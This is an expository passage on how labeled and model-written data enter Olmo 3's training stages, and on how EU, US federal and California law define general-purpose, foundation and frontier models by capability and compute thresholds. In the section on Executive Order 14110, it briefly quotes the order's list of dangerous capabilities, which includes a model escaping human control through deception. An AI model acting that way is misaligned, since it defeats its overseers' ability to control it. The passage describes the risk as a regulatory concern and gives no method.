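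Later studies separate the effect of translations from the effect of other text that mixes languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removed all bilingual documents from a training set, and average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translated documents, which were 10 to 17 percent of the bilingual text, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring only the documents that switch between languages, which were a much larger share, raised it to just 12.4. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong language. The model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44 percent of the time when asked for it, compared with 87 percent for the original model.

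*OpenSeal* (2026) made a similar comparison while adapting a model to Southeast Asian languages. It replaced the translations in the training text with unrelated sentences in the same languages. Scores fell from 31.12 to 22.03 for translation out of English and from 38.04 to 23.19 for translation into English. Scores on two tests of reasoning and inference did not change significantly, so the benefit of the paired translations was fairly specific to translation.

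The timing of translations in training also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received translations at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once the translations ran out. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) had more success with early translations. It first joined each document to its translation and later switched to ordinary pretraining, which improved both translation and general language understanding over ordinary pretraining with the same budget. One possible reason is that the second stage still used text in both languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) is more skeptical, but tests a different benefit. It varied the share of translated pairs in the training text of four English-Finnish models to see whether the pairs help a model represent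 both languages the same way internally.

### Labels in the quality filter

Ettinger and colleagues used labels to help choose the web pages for training Olmo 3, although nobody labeled the pages individually. They trained a small classifier to score page quality. Its positive examples came from four collections of questions with answers and chatbot conversations, including ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms. Its negative examples were a sample of general web text. Each label therefore recorded only which collection a text came from, and the classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble explanations and chat.

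The developers used the classifier's scores to sort the pages on each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels, then dropped the lowest levels and repeated the highest. In one of their examples, the worst 40 percent of pages are removed and the best 5 percent appear seven times. Human annotators also influenced the selection of academic documents by helping to work out which types are unsuitable because they contain private information. Other language models then applied the resulting rules.

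Olmo 3 was not trained to predict quality scores, just as GPT-2 was not trained to predict the Reddit upvotes used to select its web pages. The text can still be called unlabeled as a source of training targets, although its developers needed labels to prepare it.

### Answers written for late pretraining

Midtraining is a short, late part of pretraining on text chosen to improve particular skills. The network still predicts the next token, but Ettinger and colleagues mark about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens as synthetic. Some examples are:

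- GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turned posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens.
- Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model, wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, which supplied 3 billion. Its prompts included rules adapted from the instructions that earlier projects had given to human annotators.
- The developers generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 existing mathematics problems, and added solutions.
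- Flan, a collection that puts the questions and answers of existing test datasets into templates, supplied 5 billion tokens.

The total of 57.5 billion overstates the amount of labeled data because it includes ordinary web pages and computer code that a model had rewritten. But much of the rest consists of answers written by a model. Training on these answers is still self-supervised, since the network predicts the next token and the targets come from the text itself. The data is not all unlabeled, however, because developers had many of the answers produced specifically for training.

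These additions helped even before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues trained two models on the same number of tokens, one with instructions and written-out reasoning in its data and one without. The first scored higher in every category, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8, with the largest gain in mathematics. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found an average gain of 19 percent from adding reasoning data during pretraining. Later fine-tuning could not fully reproduce the gain, even with more data. Moving such data from post-training into pretraining therefore produces a different model, although the finished model has learned from labeled examples either way.

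A model doesn't always benefit from having an answer in its training text. The Olmo team found that some midtraining sources contained questions from the tests they planned to use. Removing them lowered the score on DROP, a reading test with more than 60,000 training examples in sources such as Flan. But removing the questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, slightly raised the score on that test. A likely explanation is that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

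The next stage trains Olmo 3 to handle longer documents. Two thirds of the text comes from the midtraining mix, and much of the rest is long academic documents. The developers used an older Olmo model to write questions, such as how many times a certain word occurs, and inserted them into some of these academic documents.

### Responses copied from other models

In supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 learns to produce a given response to a prompt. The term "unlabeled" is hardest to defend at this stage, because someone has to supply the response, which the prompt doesn't contain.

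Many of the prompts used to train Olmo 3 Think came from people, including about 83,000 from real conversations with chatbots. But other models wrote almost all of the responses. Two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of them, including the reasoning. Programs then removed many of the bad responses. For some programming tasks, for instance, GPT-4.1 wrote tests, and the developers kept only the code that passed.

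Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can pass on unwanted behaviors along with skills. Ettinger and colleagues deleted responses that mentioned other developers, because a model trained on them may misidentify itself. They also removed reasoning that repeated itself or contained too many Chinese characters. Whisper's developers had a similar problem when their model learned from transcripts to guess speakers' names.

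Distillation also makes it harder to determine how much human annotation a model depends on. Anyone can inspect the responses that Olmo 3 learned from, but Alibaba has not published the training data of the Qwen models that wrote many of them. Even a fully documented model can therefore depend on the work of annotators its developers can't identify.

### Preferences without people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its ratings serve as the reward. Olmo 3's preference training uses a simpler method, direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on the pairs themselves. The loss for one pair is

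**L = −log σ(β × (Δ₁ − Δ₂))**

Here Δ₁ is how much the average log-probability of a token in the better response has risen since this stage began, and Δ₂ is the same for the worse response. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 5 for Olmo 3. Δ₁ and Δ₂ both start at zero, so the loss starts at −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training raises Δ₁ to 0.02 and lowers Δ₂ to −0.02, the loss falls to about 0.60.

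The formula can be used only once one response has been labeled better than the other. Ettinger and colleagues do not describe any comparisons made by people. For Olmo 3 Think, they paired a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. For the version that answers without reasoning first, they also used GPT-4.1 to rate some sets of four responses, and paired the best response in each set with the worst.

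In one experiment, this label was useful even though the better responses were no longer useful as examples to copy. An early version of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. Its average fell to 64.5 when the developers fine-tuned it further on the better responses alone, but rose to 72.9 when they instead trained it on the same responses paired with worse ones.

### Checked answers

In the last stage, Olmo 3 writes its own responses, and each response receives a score. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. For programming, it runs tests. For prompts with precise instructions, such as a length limit, it checks whether the response follows them. For general conversation, Qwen3 32B judges the response, sometimes against a reference answer.

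The model makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

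This method needs far less labeled text than fine-tuning, because a reference answer can be a single number while the model's reasoning is thousands of tokens long. But it still needs an outside standard for judging whether answers are correct. People wrote some of the reference answers, including those to a set of college exam questions, and GPT-4.1 extracted others from existing responses.

For another version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the developers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using about 13,300 mathematics problems. Its scores on competition mathematics rose sharply within a few hundred training steps. When the developers assigned rewards at random instead, scores on the same kind of test did not improve. They ran this control to check that the model hadn't memorized the test questions, but it also shows that the improvement depended on information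 in the answers.

### A dataset, a stage or a finished model

"Trained on unlabeled data" describes the dataset for the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining fairly well. Nobody annotated its 5.93 trillion tokens for this training, although some of the text contains answers, and labels were used to help select the text. The phrase is doubtful for pretraining as a whole, because midtraining adds billions of tokens of answers produced for that purpose. It is false for the finished model, and even RL-Zero, which has no fine-tuning stage, learned from checked answers.

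One defense of the phrase is that labeled data make up a tiny share of Olmo 3's training text. All the synthetic midtraining text and fine-tuning data together come to about 103 billion tokens, or 1.7 percent of the text in the table. Adding the entire long-context stage raises the share to only 2.5 percent. If the claim is that developers can gather most of their text without paying annotators, this share is the right measure, and Olmo 3 supports the claim.

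The share of tokens is a poor measure of influence, though. Olmo 3 7B averaged 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests after pretraining and 59.8 after midtraining, which added less than 2 percent more text. Better web pages and changes in the training settings could explain part of that gain. But in a separate trial, midtraining on a mix without the mathematics, code and reasoning data produced an average of only 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, which was the same size. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the specialized data, much of which consisted of problems with solutions.

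The objection is partly right, since the small labeled share is effective only because of the large unlabeled one. A network with random parameters would fail all eight attempts at nearly every mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. Pretraining gives the model enough ability to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning then uses the labels to identify which attempts to reward.

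An accurate description of a model's training data has to name the training stage. Olmo 3 can be described as "pretrained mostly on text that nobody annotated for the purpose" because this covers only pretraining, and the model was trained on labeled data later.

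## The general-purpose AI model in EU law

EU law defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what the model can do. The definition mentions self-supervision without requiring it and never uses the word "unlabeled", so a company doesn't have to work out which stage of training that word describes. The EU's institutions tried several other wordings first.

### The earlier drafts

The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. That works for a program that checks identities, but a program that answers questions on any subject has no single purpose to assess. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed a definition of "general purpose AI system" for such programs. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) quotes the definition, which covers systems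 that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". The Council's other examples include translation, question answering and pattern detection.

Each of these is a single function, so a program that did only one of them could qualify. A speech recognizer would qualify, for instance, even though it only turns sound into text. Uuk and colleagues warn that the definition might even cover linear regression, which predicts one number from others by fitting a straight line. Linear regression detects patterns, and people use it for tasks as different as analyzing medical studies and predicting house prices.

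Companies found the draft definition hard to apply. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein in which 45 percent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under it, and another 13 percent were unsure. The start-ups classified their own products, so the survey measures how they read the definition rather than how many had built systems like GPT-3. But a definition that nearly half of them thought covered their systems was of little use for singling out unusual ones.

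Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022. They define a general-purpose system as one that can "accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks", including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. The last condition separates a system with unplanned abilities from a bundle of single-purpose programs. In *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, they point out that the training method doesn't matter. Their examples include Gato, which learned by supervised learning, and MuZero, which learned by reinforcement learning. The weakness of their definition is that it depends on what the developer planned. A model deliberately trained on every task its developer could think of would have fewer unplanned abilities, and so a weaker claim to be general.

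In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that used the term "foundation model" and defined it much as Stanford had, by broad data, scale and adaptability to many tasks. The final Act dropped both the term and the reference to broad data. Like Gutierrez and colleagues, it uses the phrase "distinct tasks", but it applies the phrase to models as well as systems.

### Article 3(63) clause by clause

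Under Article 3(63) of the final Act, a general-purpose AI model is an AI model that meets three conditions:

- It "displays significant generality".
- It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
- It "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications".

The definition applies however the company places the model on the market, for example as a download or through an online interface. It expressly includes models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

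The clause about self-supervision begins with "including where", which makes it an illustration. Article 3(63) therefore also covers models trained in other ways, just as a parking rule for "vehicles, including where they are electric" also applies to diesel cars. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain its articles, support this reading. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, quotes recital 97, according to which developers typically train these models "through various methods, such as self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning". Supervised learning isn't listed, but "such as" means the list isn't exhaustive.

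A model trained entirely on labeled data can therefore qualify as a general-purpose AI model if it is general enough. An earlier section imagined a version of GPT-2 for which paid annotators supplied every next word in the training data. That version would have the same status under Article 3(63) as the real GPT-2.

Self-supervision is still evidence that a model is general-purpose. Recital 98 states that a model should be considered general and competent at a wide range of tasks if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The recital doesn't settle whether a billion-parameter model trained on labeled data qualifies, so its provider has to assess what the model can do. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI models because they can produce varied content for many tasks.

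Article 3(63) doesn't mention adaptation, which is central to the Stanford definition. Some models can do many tasks only after fine-tuning, and the article doesn't specify whether abilities gained that way count as the original model's. Gutierrez and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by including "or be adapted to accomplish" in their earlier definition.

The research exception ends when a company places the model on the market. Recital 97 also normally exempts purely internal use from the duties, as long as it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

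### How many tasks, and how well

Applying the second condition requires counting tasks, and the result depends heavily on which list is used. Uuk and colleagues compare several lists that the EU could have used. O*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which treat "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, but it also groups work into 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, such as finding the legal moves in a chess position. Uuk and colleagues also discuss a proposal to require a minimum number of tasks, for example ten, from an official EU list. The European Commission decided that a precise list was not feasible because these models are so varied.

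"Competently" is just as hard to apply. Without that word, a simple autocomplete program might qualify because, as Uuk and colleagues note, it could in theory finish a complex report, though poorly. Neither Article 3(63) nor recitals 97 to 99 specify how well a model has to perform, or whether to judge its performance against people, other models or users' needs.

In its 2025 draft guidelines, the AI Office concluded that a model trained only on speech should qualify as general-purpose if it matched text-generating general-purpose models in both range and performance. This implies a comparison with other models but doesn't set a minimum. In the same draft, the AI Office called benchmarks too immature to be the basis for classification. In the final guidelines, the Commission says only that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

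### The Commission's compute test

Since the Commission couldn't list the tasks, it looked for a criterion that companies could check easily. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets both parts of a test:

- Its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

The European Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower, but includes them in its test for general-purpose models because they can produce many kinds of visual content. The test has no criterion about self-supervision or labels.

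The AI Office's draft set the compute threshold at 10²² FLOP and covered any model that could generate text or images. A model above the threshold would have counted as general-purpose unless evidence showed otherwise. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the earlier threshold as creating a "rebuttable presumption" and the final one as "indicative". The difference may be small in practice because both versions allow exceptions.

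The Commission says that 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The formula from the first section, C ≈ 6 × N × D, gives the number of training tokens this implies:

D ≈ 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion tokens.

The draft threshold implies a tenth as many tokens, about 1.7 trillion. The guidelines' annex gives token counts for six language models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, ranging from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion. The higher threshold therefore fits recent practice for small models. Larger models reach the higher threshold with less data, about 2.4 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters.

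One of the annex's examples fits the formula poorly. The Commission estimates from chip-hours that a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By the formula, that would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. The chips may have run well below the 50 percent of peak speed that the Commission assumed, or the training may have included work that the formula leaves out.

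Such differences matter most near the threshold. The AI Office's draft estimated the compute of the image generator described in the first section at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The final guidelines lowered this to about 10²³ because they assume that its chips ran at 50 percent of peak speed rather than 56 percent. At 46 percent, the estimate would fall just below the threshold. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, so if a provider reports 9 × 10²² FLOP, the true value could be between 6.3 × 10²² and 1.17 × 10²³.

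The Commission raised the threshold because several models in the draft's annex had been trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. Academic groups or nonprofits had trained these models purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This is a good reason not to burden such groups, but it doesn't show that their models lacked generality.

The new threshold also departs from recital 98. One model in the draft's annex had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. That is a large amount of data by most standards, so the model seems to be general-purpose under recital 98, but its training compute was only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the final threshold. The 600-million-parameter model from the first section is too small for recital 98 but above the compute threshold.

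### Exceptions in both directions

A general-purpose model must have significant generality and be able to do a wide range of tasks competently. A model that passes the compute test but, exceptionally, lacks either quality is not general-purpose, while one that fails the test can still qualify if it has both. The table shows how the European Commission classifies its own examples.

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the test, according to the Commission | General-purpose AI model |
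|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Text model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Speech generated from text | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Image enlargement | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Repair of damaged images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Music with sung lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
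| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |

Every "no" in the last column applies only if the model can competently do just a narrow set of tasks. The developer of a music model that could also hold a conversation couldn't rely on the music example.

In 2022, the Council listed speech recognition as a generally applicable function, but by 2025 the Commission was using transcription as an example of a narrow task. Transcription models such as Whisper learn from labeled recordings, but the Commission doesn't give labels as a reason for excluding them. It relies only on the range of tasks, which is further evidence that the training method isn't a condition for being a general-purpose AI model.

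The sound-effects model is the only example that addresses quality. It can produce speech, but the speech doesn't stay consistent even over a brief conversation. The Commission doesn't count conversation among the tasks this model does competently, so competence must require more consistency than this.

The image-enlargement example seems to contain a mistake. The Commission writes that the model passes the test because it can generate images, but the final test covers only images made from text, and an enlargement model starts from another image. The reasoning fits the AI Office's draft, which used the same example but covered all image generation. Under either version, the model is not general-purpose because it does only one job.

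The Commission also dropped an example from the AI Office, which had suggested that a model trained only on computer code could fall outside the general-purpose category because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines state that text includes code but don't say whether coding is narrow, which again depends on how a regulator counts tasks.

The final guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a model below the threshold that is general enough to qualify, so developers of small but versatile models have less guidance than developers of large but narrow ones.

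### The duties of ordinary providers

According to the European Commission, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model must have technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The provider gives it to the AI Office on request. The provider must give companies that build on the model separate documentation on the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats and the tools needed to integrate it. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

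Providers of open-source models can be exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about its data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. A license doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

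In the first section, company A was the provider of a model and company B built a chatbot on it. Suppose A makes the model available only outside the EU, and B then sells the chatbot in the EU. A is still the model's provider unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU. If A ruled that out and B sells the chatbot there anyway, B takes over the provider's duties for the model.

According to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission's web page accompanying the guidelines, providers that placed models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain those models where past actions can't be undone, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps in compliance.

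The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 100 times the lower threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens.

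The European Commission also counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, it counts only compute that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters. For the higher one, it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 such examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the higher threshold.

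This can decide the classification of a model that learns from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training. It also uses a model with 200 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps only 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 8.9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The compute used to train the model that generated the text doesn't count, nor does compute used for evaluations or for generating publicly accessible data.

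A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips in advance, a provider can learn this before training begins. The provider can then argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it must prove this. It can't avoid classification by citing its safety measures, since in the Commission's view the risks still exist and need continuous management. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

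The Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, which may help a provider whose model has passed the threshold but fallen behind its competitors.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

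The European Commission, unlike Stanford's researchers, gives a rule for when further training turns one model into another. The rule depends on who does the training. If the original provider develops the model further, it is still the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

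A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the limit is one third of that, 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A law firm that fine-tunes all the parameters on 60 billion tokens of legal text uses 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.6 percent of the original compute, so it does not become the model's provider. A company that trains the model on another 4 trillion tokens uses 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40 percent, so it becomes a provider, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.

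Under the AI Office's draft, even the law firm would have become a provider. The draft set the limit at a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. The final rule is far more lenient for companies that fine-tune large models, and the Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet it. The rule could exclude some important modifications, since Olmo 3's midtraining greatly improved the model's mathematics with less than 2 percent more text.

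A company that can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model has to use a fixed limit. For an ordinary model, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The company in the example above would reach it after about 560 billion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion, so secrecy about the original model can make its modifiers responsible sooner. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of such a model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

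The final rule also leaves a gap that the draft had closed. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10²⁴ more. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification used only 22 percent as much compute as the original training. Under the draft, the second company would have had systemic-risk duties if it knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. Under the final rule's compute thresholds alone, neither company has those duties. The Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed the model, or designate the result as a model with systemic risk.

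### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(63) unchanged. Its amendments to Article 3 revise the meaning of "safety component" and add definitions for two sizes of company. The regulation also postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

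The amendment does affect how providers show that they comply. They can follow a code of practice, a voluntary set of measures that the AI Office and the member states' AI board have assessed as adequate. The amendment removes the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU, but providers can still rely on the code or demonstrate compliance in another way.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose now also has more influence on who supervises the products built on it. The AI Office already had authority over an AI system if the same company provided both the system and its general-purpose model. The amendment extends this to companies in the same corporate group, with some exceptions. If one subsidiary trains a general-purpose model and another builds a chatbot on it, the AI Office will usually supervise the chatbot. If the model is too narrow to be general-purpose,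 a national authority will normally supervise the chatbot instead.

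## Foundation and frontier models in US law and elsewhere

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Its definitions come from state laws, bills in Congress and presidential orders, one of which is no longer in force. Most start from Stanford's "foundation model" and narrow it by size, training compute or danger, because their drafters wanted to cover only the most capable models.

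### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets five conditions:

- It is "trained on broad data".
- It "generally uses self-supervision".
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
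- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Because the classification depends on a model's capabilities, a model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards against these uses.

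The self-supervision condition resembles Stanford's wording but may be stricter, because the order lists it among the conditions that each model has to meet. For a single model, "generally uses self-supervision" could mean that most of its training is self-supervised. A speech recognizer like Whisper, which learned from transcripts, would then fail the condition however capable it became. The order doesn't specify whether the phrase should be read this way.

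The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models that met this definition. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

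The lower threshold fits the definition poorly. A model trained only on protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen, but its data cover one subject and it may have few uses, so it might not be a foundation model under the order's definition. A company could tell whether to report without resolving that question, because the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold.

In a report on models whose parameters anyone can download, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, uses "foundation model" as a synonym for the order's narrower term, "dual-use foundation model". The agency acknowledges that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dangerous capabilities. The report's conclusions are therefore not meant to cover small models like BERT.

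President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its definition no longer triggers any legal requirements, but later drafters kept parts of it, including the figure of 10²⁶.

### A transparency bill for widely used models

Representative Don Beyer first proposed an AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023, two months after the executive order. That version copied most of the order's definition, including the conditions on broad training data, "generally" using self-supervision, and serious risk. It lowered the size condition to one billion parameters and required only that a model "generally" meet it.

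Keeping the danger condition was an odd choice for a transparency law. The public may want to know what data a model learned from even if the model couldn't help anyone make weapons. Under the 2023 wording, a developer could argue that its model was harmless and therefore not a foundation model, even though checking that claim might require the information the bill was meant to make developers disclose.

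Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to set rules for publishing information about the training data and algorithms of foundation models. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), a summary of the bill, developers of models with more than 10 million monthly users would have to disclose their sources of training data, safety test results and known risks. The commission would have a year to write the rules. The bill has only reached a House committee so far.

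Unlike parameter count or training compute, the number of users measures a model's reach. It also changes after training, so a model could cross the threshold without being modified, for example because a phone maker added it to a popular phone. Its developer couldn't know this in advance.

### California's three conditions

California has the most detailed US law in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

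The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry on the law, defines a foundation model as an AI model that meets three conditions:

- It was "trained on a broad data set".
- It was "designed for generality of output".
- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

The law's definition has no criteria for self-supervision, number of parameters or danger. A model trained entirely on labeled data can therefore qualify, which avoids the doubt about what "generally" requires. "Broad" and "a wide range" are as vague here as in Stanford's definition.

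The condition about generality of output is new, and it depends on what the developer intended. Stanford's "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" stressed that foundation models acquire abilities nobody planned. A model designed only to write computer code, for example, might also turn out to write good essays. It may be adaptable to many tasks, but its developer could argue that it was never designed for generality. Such a dispute is unlikely over a chatbot, because its developer advertises the range of things it can do.

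California's SB 53 also defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This closely follows the definition of an AI *system* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) finds that legal definitions of AI almost always come from one of four families, including the OECD's. Using the OECD's definition for models blurs the line between a model and the product around it, although other parts of the law sometimes treat the two separately. For example, the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

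### Counting to 10²⁶

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model that uses 500 billion parameters on each token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion training tokens.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain that model on 30 trillion tokens, then another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the finished model is a frontier model, although it would not be if only pretraining counted.

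California's law doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data. The European Commission counts that compute toward its systemic-risk threshold when the data are private. A developer that uses a lot of compute to have one model write training examples for another may therefore report a lower total in California than in the EU.

It is also unclear who has duties when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose company A uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations and company B fine-tunes the result with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds the threshold, so B's version is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company used that much alone. B is a frontier developer if A's operations count as B's. Otherwise, no company has duties for the model.

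A company can become a frontier developer before its model is finished, because the definition covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to qualify. This lets the state apply the law to models that companies use internally for months before releasing them.

### What California's definitions trigger

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies.

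| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
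| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |

The basic transparency report gives only the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

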